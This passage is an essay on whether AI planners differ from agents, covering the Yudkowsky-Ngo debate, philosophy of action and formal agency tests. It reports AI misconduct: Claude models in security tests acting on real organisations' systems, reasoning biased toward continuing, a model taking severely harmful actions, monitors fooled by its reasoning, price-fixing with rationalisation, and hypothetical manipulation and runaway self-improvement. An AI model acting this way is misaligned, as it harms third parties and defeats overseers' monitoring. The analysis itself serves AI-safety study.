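Ngo thought training could limit this harm, for example by allowing the system to output only short, general plans. Yudkowsky replied that a one-line program can safely print "go save the world", because finding that plan takes no work. The same reasoning would not apply to a short plan that people could not have thought of, since the system would have to understand many complicated things to find it.

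Ngo then asked whether training could make a system spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing its operators. Time is also a poor measure of manipulation, because a deception might take very little computing, while a system could spend hours predicting its readers' reactions just to write a clearer plan.

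### How many good plans do harm

Part of the dispute is about plans themselves, regardless of who or what finds them. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with researcher John Wentworth, who proposes imagining a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth expects most working plans to involve gaining power and resources, because these help with almost any task. He argues that most ways of gaining them would harm people, since human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them all by chance. So someone who asks for 100 plans should not expect half of them to be reasonable.

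The share of effective plans that are harmless could shrink quickly as the number of conditions for harmlessness grows. If a harmless plan must meet ten independent conditions, such as not poisoning a river, and half of all effective plans meet each one, then only 1 in 2¹⁰ effective plans, or about one in a thousand, is harmless.

But a planner doesn't pick at random from all the plans that would work. The hospital's ranker can't recommend stealing a helicopter, because theft isn't one of its three options. A language model can suggest theft, but it learned from text in which people mostly make lawful plans, so its suggestions will usually be lawful too. Wentworth's argument is strongest when nobody has written down a plan that works and the system has to search far beyond its examples.

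The objective also matters. If plans are ranked only by their chance of success, taking over every vehicle in the county beats booking one helicopter, even if it raises the chance only from 0.99 to 0.999. If an on-time delivery is worth 10,000, that improvement is worth 90, so a ranker that also weighs drawbacks would easily reject the takeover. But it weighs only the drawbacks in its formula. If the formula leaves out other patients' need for ambulances, taking those ambulances does not lower the plan's score.

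### Whether readers can check

If harmful plans are common, readers must be very good at spotting them. Suppose a reader catches 99 out of 100 harmful plans and never rejects a harmless one. If half of the plans are harmless, about one approved plan in a hundred is harmful. If only one in a thousand is harmless, about ten in eleven approved plans are harmful, even with the same reader. Real readers may do much worse, as experiments on how people use advice can show.

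In mathematics, a program can do the checking. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and found every step valid. Two organisations devoted to Lean mathematics endorsed the proof the day after its release (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

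No person has read the whole proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Some AI proofs are easier to follow. A month earlier, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement.

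People can rely on an output they can't read if they have a checker they trust. But a plan to cure cancer has no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker. Checking it would require an accurate world model of cells, hospitals and the people who work in them. A plan can also reach its goal and do terrible damage along the way, whereas a proof is correct as long as its conclusion follows. Many plans are harder to check than a proof but easier than a plan to cure cancer. NASA's virtual rover could test Claude's route because engineers know a lot about the rover and the ground in front of it. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is an attempt to build a checker for much broader questions.

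### From chess to taking over the galaxy

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument can be worded the same way for each task, but its conclusion is plainly false for chess, because ordinary chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo guessed that it was also false for the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy, but asked what makes curing cancer a similar case.

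One commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a large company is hard and entangled. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice it. Another commenter proposed that founding a company with strong competitors would cross the line, since a system that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

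Other replies argued that even chess was unsafe. To make certain of winning, a powerful planner might recommend asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, hinting at knowledge of an affair. Ngo answered that a highly capable agent might misbehave on almost any task, so the example is little evidence about whether a task *requires* such an agent. Ngo hoped that the first AI able to do some very useful piece of science would be much better at science than at gaining power.

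Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because the two abilities have so much in common. Training a system to drive red cars also gives it the ability to drive blue ones, even if it has never seen a blue car. Similarly, our ancestors evolved abilities that helped them make stone tools and outwit one another, and those abilities turned out to be enough to build nuclear reactors, even though evolution never selected for that.

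Ngo replied that human history may be a poor guide, because our ancestors had to spend their days surviving in a dangerous world and each generation had to relearn almost everything. AI developers can train a system on mathematics from the start. Yudkowsky accepted that a narrow system might prove a hard theorem by combining an enormous memory of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as people do. He also admitted that he had been unable to predict that AlphaFold would succeed with proteins at a level of general intelligence below that of humans.

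Ngo's list shows that Wentworth's argument needs to specify how difficult a task must be before the argument applies, and neither side had a way to calculate that threshold. The list does not refute the argument for the hardest tasks.

### A script for getting paperclips

Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes how a system with no goals could still produce an agent. The system is a language model that predicts text very well and keeps no memory between runs. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The owner then asks for a better way, and the model replies with a few lines of code.

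The code would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and then run those programs. This simple scaffold and the model would together be an agent pursuing paperclips. The owner reads the code but doesn't run it.

Veedrac then imagines other outcomes. The code might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one of the programs might have detected that the others were badly coordinated and written a better version of the whole system, which kept improving itself until it was out of control. The model would have been no smarter than before. It recommended an agent only because an agent is an effective way to get paperclips.

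The later steps are speculation, and each could fail. But the first step, in which a language model writes software that calls a language model, is now ordinary programming. It also exposes a weakness in the rule that a tool may only recommend, because a tool can recommend building an agent. If agents are as effective as Gwern thinks, a good planner will often recommend building one. Armstrong predicted this in 2012, arguing that a superintelligent AI would be among the most useful resources for any plan. In Veedrac's story, the owner was safe because the code was short and easy to understand, and because nothing ran it automatically.

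### How the predictions have fared

The chatbots of the early 2020s looked like a success for Karnofsky, since they had broad abilities and mostly produced text for people to use or ignore. Unlike the tools Karnofsky had described, though, they didn't list the options they had considered with a score for each. In the 2023 discussion of the old predictions, one commenter gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another commenter counted the chatbots' common sense against Karnofsky's critics. Earlier warnings had described a machine that floods a room when told to fill a cauldron, whereas a chatbot understands what the person means.

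By late 2026 Gwern's main prediction had come true. Agents were in wide use, and the leading AI companies sold models with scaffolds that let the models run commands and work for hours. People still used tools, such as maps for driving, but tools were no longer the default picture of advanced AI.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. Ngo had guessed that a system could prove the hypothesis without being a dangerous agent, and a system did help to prove it without apparent harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on this problem, did not happen. But it would be wrong to count the proof as a success for planners that do not act.

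An earlier result shows how such systems can work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, gave Claude the task, left the mathematical choices to it and mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude's first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other copies of Claude, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs, reviewed one another's work and downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new.

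This system was an agent by nearly any definition in computer science. It also fits Gwern's argument about intelligence, because it used thousands of actions on a question that a mathematician could in principle settle by thought alone. It is uncertain how much the actions helped, because Anthropic did not report any attempt by the same model without them.

People had a larger part in the November proof. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. According to this account, Claude then made much more progress and proposed a crucial and surprising length for one chain of steps in the argument. The quoted passages describe who had which ideas, but not how long Claude worked without supervision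 or what commands it ran.

The proof is therefore good evidence against the view that any AI able to solve such a problem would promptly try to seize power. Yudkowsky had not claimed this in 2021, though the conversation included more concern about a mathematical AI at Einstein's level than about a weaker one. Claude may well have worked as an agent, so the proof is weak evidence that a planner can reach this level without being one. The problem is also isolated from the world, and a computer can check the answer, so we can infer little from the result about plans for companies or cures.

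In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky read the news as a warning. He compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Such uranium is not yet fit for a weapon, but the process that made it might soon produce some that is. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

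## Acting: what turns an output into an action

The hospital's ranker illustrates Yudkowsky's "one line of outer shell command". Its code ends with an instruction to display the top option. If a programmer changes "display" to "execute", the word "van" goes to the transport company as a booking instead of appearing on a screen. The ranking code and its output stay the same. Whether the ranker now acts depends on what an action is. The philosopher Donald Davidson emphasized an action's causes, Harry Frankfurt the agent's control during the action, and Michael Bratman the commitments that an intention creates.

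### Davidson: the right causes

Davidson argued in 1963 that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief cause what they do. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) explains that, on this view, the desire can be any favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and the belief is that this action is of that kind. For example, someone may flip a switch because they want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it.

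The same event can be described in several ways, and Davidson counted it as someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. A person who flips a switch to turn on a light may also alert a prowler outside. The person has then alerted the prowler, though not intentionally. Similarly, a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea, and thereby fires a torpedo, has sunk a ship by mistake, because the officer meant to press the button. If a wave had thrown the officer against the button, the torpedo would have done the same damage, but the officer would not have sunk the ship, because nothing the officer did was intentional.

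The ranker has a rough stand-in for a belief, the 0.90 beside the van, and a rough stand-in for a desire, the value V. Suppose we accept both and count printing "van" as an intentional answer to the manager's request. After the programmer's change, the same output sends a van, so the ranker has sent one. But if nobody has updated its world model, it has nothing like a belief that its output sends vehicles, so, like the officer who wanted tea, it didn't intend that effect. If we reject the stand-ins, printing "van" was never an action, and giving it further effects doesn't make it one. On Davidson's account, then, the new line can change what a system has done only if the system's output was already an action.

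Davidson saw a difficulty in his own account. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. For an act to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

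Software can go wrong like this too. Suppose the ranker puts the helicopter first, but the word "helicopter" is too long for the booking system and crashes it. An emergency script then books the default vehicle, which happens to be a helicopter. The ranker's output caused a helicopter to leave, but only by accident. Di Nucci argues that such cases trouble us because nobody is in control of what happens, and that a theory of action should therefore start from control.

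### Frankfurt: guidance while the action is under way

Frankfurt had proposed this in *The problem of action* (1978). He accepted that actions have causes but denied that any particular kind of causal history makes them actions. As Aguilar (2020) explains in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, Frankfurt objected that causal theories look only at what came before the action. The conditions they require could lapse just as the person begins to act. At the hospital, those conditions would usually have lapsed by then, because the ranker finishes running before the van leaves the yard.

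For Frankfurt, a bodily movement is an action if the person guides it as it happens. Guided behaviour can be adjusted to compensate for interference, but the adjustments need not occur. His example is a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to step in. Frankfurt did not count every self-correcting process as an action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, for example, but this isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

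Two versions of the hospital's program might send the same booking. The first then stops, while the second follows the van's position, ready to send the driver a new route. If the trip goes smoothly, the two programs send identical messages, but on Frankfurt's account only the second could be guiding the delivery.

The first program might still perform the smaller action of sending the booking. Aguilar makes an exception for "ballistic" actions, which are over too quickly for anyone to correct. A booking that takes a few milliseconds could be one. The new line may therefore be enough for booking a van but not for delivering vaccines.

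The problem of the pupils also arises in software. If the scaffold resends failed bookings without calling the planner, the scaffold is making the adjustments. The planner and scaffold together may then be guiding the delivery, even though the planner alone is not.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that guidance isn't necessary for action. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023), an essay written for Mele's course, describes two of his cases. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the coasting driver if he decided to intervene, but he never decides to. His coasting still seems to be his action, although he couldn't have changed it. In the second, a reckless driver isn't prepared to intervene because he has resolved to keep coasting whatever happens. Carter answers the second case by taking preparedness to require only the ability to intervene, which the reckless driver has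 because he would brake if he saw his family standing in the road.

The demon case is harder to dismiss. Its hospital equivalent is a tracking program whose permission to reroute vans has expired unnoticed. But the demon case is persuasive largely because the driver clearly intends to coast. If a program isn't ready to correct the delivery and has nothing like an intention, little else could make the delivery its action. Many defenders of causal theories have also moved closer to Frankfurt. According to Aguilar, they now describe intentions as states that start an action and then sustain, guide and monitor it. A ranker that shuts down after sending a booking would fail that test too.

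### Bratman: settling the matter

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that intentions are not just combinations of desires and beliefs. People often decide in advance what they will do, even between options they find equally attractive, and then organise other decisions around that choice. Someone who knows there is time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

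Bratman argued that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and the player knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is still sensible, because it raises his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it, because by the same reasoning he would also have intended to hit the second, which he knew was impossible in combination with the first. Bratman concluded that acting intentionally requires intending something, though not necessarily the thing one ends up doing.

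Bratman describes in *Rational Planning Agency* how earlier plans shape later thinking by settling some questions, raising new ones about means, and ruling out options that conflict with them. Suppose the hospital has 60 combinations to choose from, made up of three vehicles, four crews and five departure times. Once it has settled on the van, 20 remain, and it can turn down a request to use the van for something else that afternoon. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built this idea into a design for artificial agents in which a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent must do.

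The ranker doesn't settle anything in this sense, because it keeps no record of its earlier choice. If someone runs it again an hour later with slightly different probabilities, it may put another vehicle first. Changing "display" to "execute" does not change this. To come closer to Bratman's account, the hospital would have to store the decision, keep later plans consistent with it, and specify what would justify reopening it. A scheduling program could do all of this while only printing timetables, so it would have much of the structure of an intention without carrying anything out. A program that sends one booking and keeps no record of it does carry something out, but lacks that structure.

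### The critique from reinforcement learning

In Bratman's picture, people decide what to do and then work out how to do it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract anonymized for review, argues that this order is wrong. It draws on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience how actions change its situation and how good the results are, then uses this world model to simulate series of actions before choosing one. The abstract defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment". If that is right, planning is a way of deliberating, so an intention can't end deliberation before planning begins.

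The plan with the van at noon and the helicopter as a backup shows what the critics have in mind. With V at 10,000, calling the helicopter after a breakdown is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 900 = 9,000. The hospital expects to need it in eight trips out of 100, so the score for sending the van is

0.90 × 10,000 + 0.08 × 9,000 − 300 = 9,420

If the helicopter isn't available at two, the middle term disappears and the van scores 8,700, less than the 9,000 for sending the helicopter at noon. So the planner has to work out what it would do about a breakdown before it can decide whether to send the van. The goal can also depend on the means, because if V is low enough, no vehicle is worth its fare and the best choice is not to deliver.

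As evidence, the abstract cites experiments in which people make a first choice that affects, with some probability, which options they get next. Their first choices reflect both those probabilities and the value of the later options. This is good evidence that people look ahead to the means when they choose, but it isn't strong evidence against intentions, because people could simulate this way and then commit to the result.

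The disagreement is partly about the word "plan". Bratman noted that it can mean an abstract structure or the state of mind of someone who has adopted that structure, and he used it for the state of mind. The critics are describing how someone might find the structure. A system with unlimited computing power could simulate everything again at every moment and might never need to settle on anything. The hospital can't do that, and its drivers need to know which vehicle to load. Frequent reconsideration makes more sense for a limited system when its surroundings change quickly than when they hardly change.

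### The closed road

Suppose the hospital sends the van at noon, and at one o'clock a landslide closes the coast road. The program that sent the booking has already stopped running, so it will not respond. A human driver would turn round and look for another way, but a driverless van following a fixed list of turns would stop at the barrier with the vaccines still inside.

A program that follows the van's position can compare the options that remain. The 300 already spent on the van is the same under every option, so it no longer affects the choice.

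| Option at one o'clock | On time | Further cost | Score if V = 1,000 | Score if V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the barrier | 0.10 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Take the inland road | 0.80 | 40 | 760 | 7,960 |
| Have a helicopter collect the vaccines | 0.99 | 900 | 90 | 9,000 |

The program sends the van inland at the lower value and calls the helicopter at the higher one. In both cases it is guiding the delivery, because it detects the change and responds in a way that still serves the goal. The program that only sent the booking started a delivery but left the driver to respond to any changes.

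The idea that purpose depends on this kind of correction is older than artificial intelligence. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, held that in a voluntary action we select "a specific purpose, not a specific movement". A fixed list of turns specifies the movement, so it serves the purpose only while the road is as the programmer expected.

In the online essay *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint treats an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that it reaches its target in many surroundings. Flint compares several ways to build a self-driving car. One car follows turns an engineer programmed for a single known route. Another responds to its sensors by fixed rules, such as moving left when a vehicle on the right comes too close. A third simulates many possible plans for the next few seconds or minutes,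 picks one and starts to carry it out, then observes the traffic again and searches for a new plan.

The third car has one feedback loop inside another. The inner loop improves a plan in the computer, and the outer loop moves the car along the road. The ranker has only the inner kind of process. Flint points out that the loops complicate each other, because the car's movements affect other drivers, whose reactions affect the car's next simulation. Like Demski, he also notes that plants adapt very well without any known internal search.

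These loops bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a planner and an agent differ by one line. A critic in an online discussion objected that you have to think while carrying out plans, "not just while you're generating them". The critic accepted that the difference might be one line "in the limit", but thought this limiting case misleading about realistic systems. Suppose a journey has ten stages, and each goes as planned with probability 0.95. A program that never checks the results completes the journey with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A program that notices and repairs four out of five failures completes each stage with probability 0.99 and the whole journey with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

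The reply in that discussion was that a system can produce good next steps on request, given what has happened so far, without carrying them out itself. A language model in a scaffold fits this description well, because it can replan from each result the scaffold returns. So the critic is right that acting well takes more than executing a finished plan, but if a system can already plan from new observations, the extra code that connects it to the world may still be short. Connecting a planner that can't use such observations would achieve much less.

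Feedback may not be enough either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, lists five elements that a system must have, at least in part, to be an agent: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way of weighing what matters in the situation. The paper focuses mainly on how a system decides whether to act at all. A tracking program that detects the closure but sends nothing, because it also detects that the driver has already turned inland, may have made the right decision, and it exercises control by not intervening, as Frankfurt's coasting driver does.

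### Giving advice as an action

Displaying a recommendation also does something. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with the same words. In one example, a man says "Shoot her!" (the locutionary act). In saying it, he may be urging or advising someone to shoot (the illocutionary act), and by saying it, he may persuade them (the perlocutionary act).

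In the same way, the ranker displays the word "van", and the display serves as a recommendation, which may persuade the staff to book the van. If they understand the recommendation but book the ferry, it was still a recommendation. So even the version that only displays its output might perform an action, though it would be advising rather than delivering.

Whether words count as advice depends on their setting. Austin observed that saying the right words at a wedding does not marry anyone if the speaker lacks the authority. Similarly, "van" is a recommendation when it appears on a screen that the hospital has told its staff to consult, but not when it appears on a programmer's test screen. The hospital's instruction works rather like the line of code that sends bookings, except that it relies on people to act on the output.

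It is less clear who is giving the advice. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle described advising as telling people what is best for them. A sincere adviser believes that the action will benefit the listener. The ranker has at most a stand-in for such a belief, and it can't take on a commitment to the staff. A simpler view is that the hospital or the software company advises the staff through the ranker, much as a highway authority warns drivers with a sign. This view is less convincing for a chatbot that composes advice no one at the company has seen. We can't answer the question from the listener's reaction, since the students in Garfinkel's experiment took random answers for advice.

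Advice can also meet Frankfurt's test for guidance. Suppose a chatbot recommends the helicopter, reads the manager's objection about cost, and changes its argument until the manager agrees. It has only displayed text, but it has observed the manager's reactions and adjusted to them. It may be guiding the manager more closely than the one-line dispatcher guides the van. A tool AI that holds conversations can therefore steer its user without being connected to a booking system.

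### Stating one action and taking another

If we change "display" to "execute", we assume that the system would do what it says should be done, but language models sometimes don't. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models games where they repeatedly chose among buttons with unknown average payouts. A player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

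A well-known rule for such games adds a bonus to each button's average payout. In a standard version,

score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. Suppose one button has paid 0.6 on average over 40 presses and another 0.5 over ten. Their scores are about 1.04 and 1.38, so the rule picks the second button, while a greedy player picks the first.

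The researchers asked a model to work out the rule's choice in writing and then act on it. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the greedy button 58 per cent of the time and the button the rule recommended only 21 per cent. Further training with rewards for its choices narrowed the gap. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and pressing the greedy button does no harm in a game. Still, the result shows that a model can make a correct recommendation and take a wrong action within a few sentences, much as Leela's chess network found winning moves and then favoured others.

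In a more recent case, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than Gemma, had described price-fixing as unethical but then engaged in it during a simulated business test and rationalised doing so. Gemma failed to apply a calculation it had just written out, whereas Fable produced reasons for setting its earlier judgement aside. An observer could not have predicted Fable's actions from the opinion it gave when asked, or that opinion from the reasons it gave while acting. Both cases are further reason not to judge a dispatcher by testing the ranker inside it.

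### When the simulation is real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and later found the fourth, which it had missed in its first search.

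The commands affected real systems, whatever the instructions said, because the connection was open; if it had been closed, the same commands would have affected only the test. The models also observed the results of their commands and adjusted their next steps, over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. This repeated adjustment is far more than a single output that happens to reach the world, and it closely fits Frankfurt's idea of guidance.

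On Davidson's account, the models' beliefs also matter, though not to whether they acted. A model that sincerely believed its target was a simulation would resemble the officer who wanted tea, because it would have affected a real organisation without intending to. Anthropic explained the incidents in roughly this way in July but withdrew the explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

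Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was in a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic edited the evidence shown to the model to make a simulation less plausible, then ran it again. The model became more likely to mention possible harm to real people or systems, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence against a simulation was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results without the history of the task, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions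 that allowed it to continue. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the network's activations that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

Anthropic later built a simulated replica of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, and no real organisation was harmed. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what the results imply for real settings.

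Monitoring programs, like readers, can mistake a real action for a simulated one if they rely on how it is labelled. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated, with nothing real at stake.

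## Formal tests for agency, applied to a planner

Causes, control and commitments are hard to observe in a program, so some researchers have looked for tests based only on what a system does, or would do if its surroundings changed. Most of these tests build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance, by contrast, means predicting its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do, without first finding a goal inside it.

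*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three cases. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are equally simple descriptions. A program that plays Go is a strong case for the intentional stance. This is true even of AlphaGo's network when it picks moves without search, because a full mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

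The ranker is about as borderline a case of agency as the thermostat, since its formula is enough to predict its output. Nobody can predict a language model's advice by reading its parameters, so its users have to think about what it seems to be aiming at. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Whether the stance is useful depends on who is predicting, so it doesn't sharply separate agents from other systems. In 2020, a year before his conversation with Yudkowsky about planners, Richard Ngo listed six features that make a system goal-directed, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

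| Feature | Meaning | The ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | No |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones | Barely, with three short options |
| Consequentialism | It judges plans by their outcomes | Yes |
| Scale | It takes distant and long-term effects into account | No, only one delivery |
| Coherence | All of it works towards the plan it judges best | Unclear, since it carries nothing out |
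| Flexibility | It changes its plans as circumstances change | Only if someone runs it again |

A language model in a scaffold does better on most of these features because it can make long plans and revise them after each result. But the list doesn't specify how much of each feature is enough or how to measure it.

### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a test for agency that researchers could run as an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that determines the system's action in each situation. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were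 wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

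If it heads left, the probability is 0.30.

An ordinary causal diagram of this example would have three variables: the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which determines how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice.

The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the others respond. If q falls to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, so the mouse should start heading left. If p falls to 0.25 instead, the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, so it should head left to land on the right. Each change has to last for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it, because a mouse that doesn't react to a secret change in a single round may still be an agent.

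To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter cuts the link between its position and the cheese, so that it gets cheese equally often wherever it lands. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The algorithm labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent finds its best policy in every altered world, which real animals and programs often fail to do. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When a person and a robot want the same thing, the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent, and it could do the same with a hospital's staff and the program advising them.

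### An adviser that counts as an agent

Another of their examples, the "actor-critic" design common in reinforcement learning, bears directly on advisory systems because one part of the system advises another. The critic estimates the reward from each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. At the hospital, a critic would output 600 for the van, 500 for the ferry and 90 for the helicopter, and an actor would book the van.

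The critic's goal is to minimize (R − Y)², where Y is the reward it predicted for the chosen action and R is the reward that follows. When the roads get worse, the most accurate predictions change, so the critic's policy changes too. The actor's policy is always to take the action with the highest predicted reward, so it doesn't respond to the roads as long as the critic's predictions stay the same. The algorithm classifies both as agents, with different goals. An adviser that only states expected rewards is therefore an agent by this definition.

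This result corrects a mistake in safety analysis. The researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw the same system with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is to match its prediction to the reward. But the critic and actor together clearly do pursue high rewards. Kenton and colleagues' method gives a diagram with two agents or, if the modeller leaves out the details, one agent that pursues reward. A reader of their online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, preferred this one-agent version, in which the critic is just part of how the actor decides.

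The same reasoning applies to the hospital's forecaster if its developers score it for accuracy and retrain it when conditions change. Even a predictor with consequence-invariant training would probably count as an agent in this thin sense, because changing what its developers score would change its answers. The test is more useful for identifying what the system aims at. A critic that aims at accurate numbers is very different from one that aims at a particular delivery, even if both only print numbers.

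### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

If someone reverses a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. In Levine's version, someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, and it keeps running the air conditioner as the room gets colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

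They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the policy and the training process together pass the test. Once training stops, the policy no longer changes, so it will generally fail the test on its own. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

The ranker fits this pattern. If a storm washes away half the road and nobody updates the ranker's table, it still recommends the van. A system made up of the ranker and a programmer who keeps the table up to date would adapt.

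Language models make the distinction harder to apply, because a model with frozen parameters can still respond to new information. If a user tells it that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other button. One could describe this as a new policy for pressing buttons, or as an unchanged policy of reading the instructions and then pressing a button. The test's result depends on which description the modeller chooses.

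### The contrary dispatcher

The definition suggests a test for the hospital. Suppose someone has mixed up two codes in the booking system, so the dispatcher sends the ferry when it receives "van" and the van when it receives "ferry". At V = 1,000, a van delivery scores 600 and a ferry delivery scores 500.

Two systems could be giving the advice, and both have information about the mix-up. The reporter prints the name of the vehicle with the highest score. The steerer predicts what will happen after each word it could print, then prints the word with the best predicted result.

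| System | Ordinary dispatcher | Contrary dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Prints "van", van leaves, 600 | Prints "van", ferry leaves, 500 |
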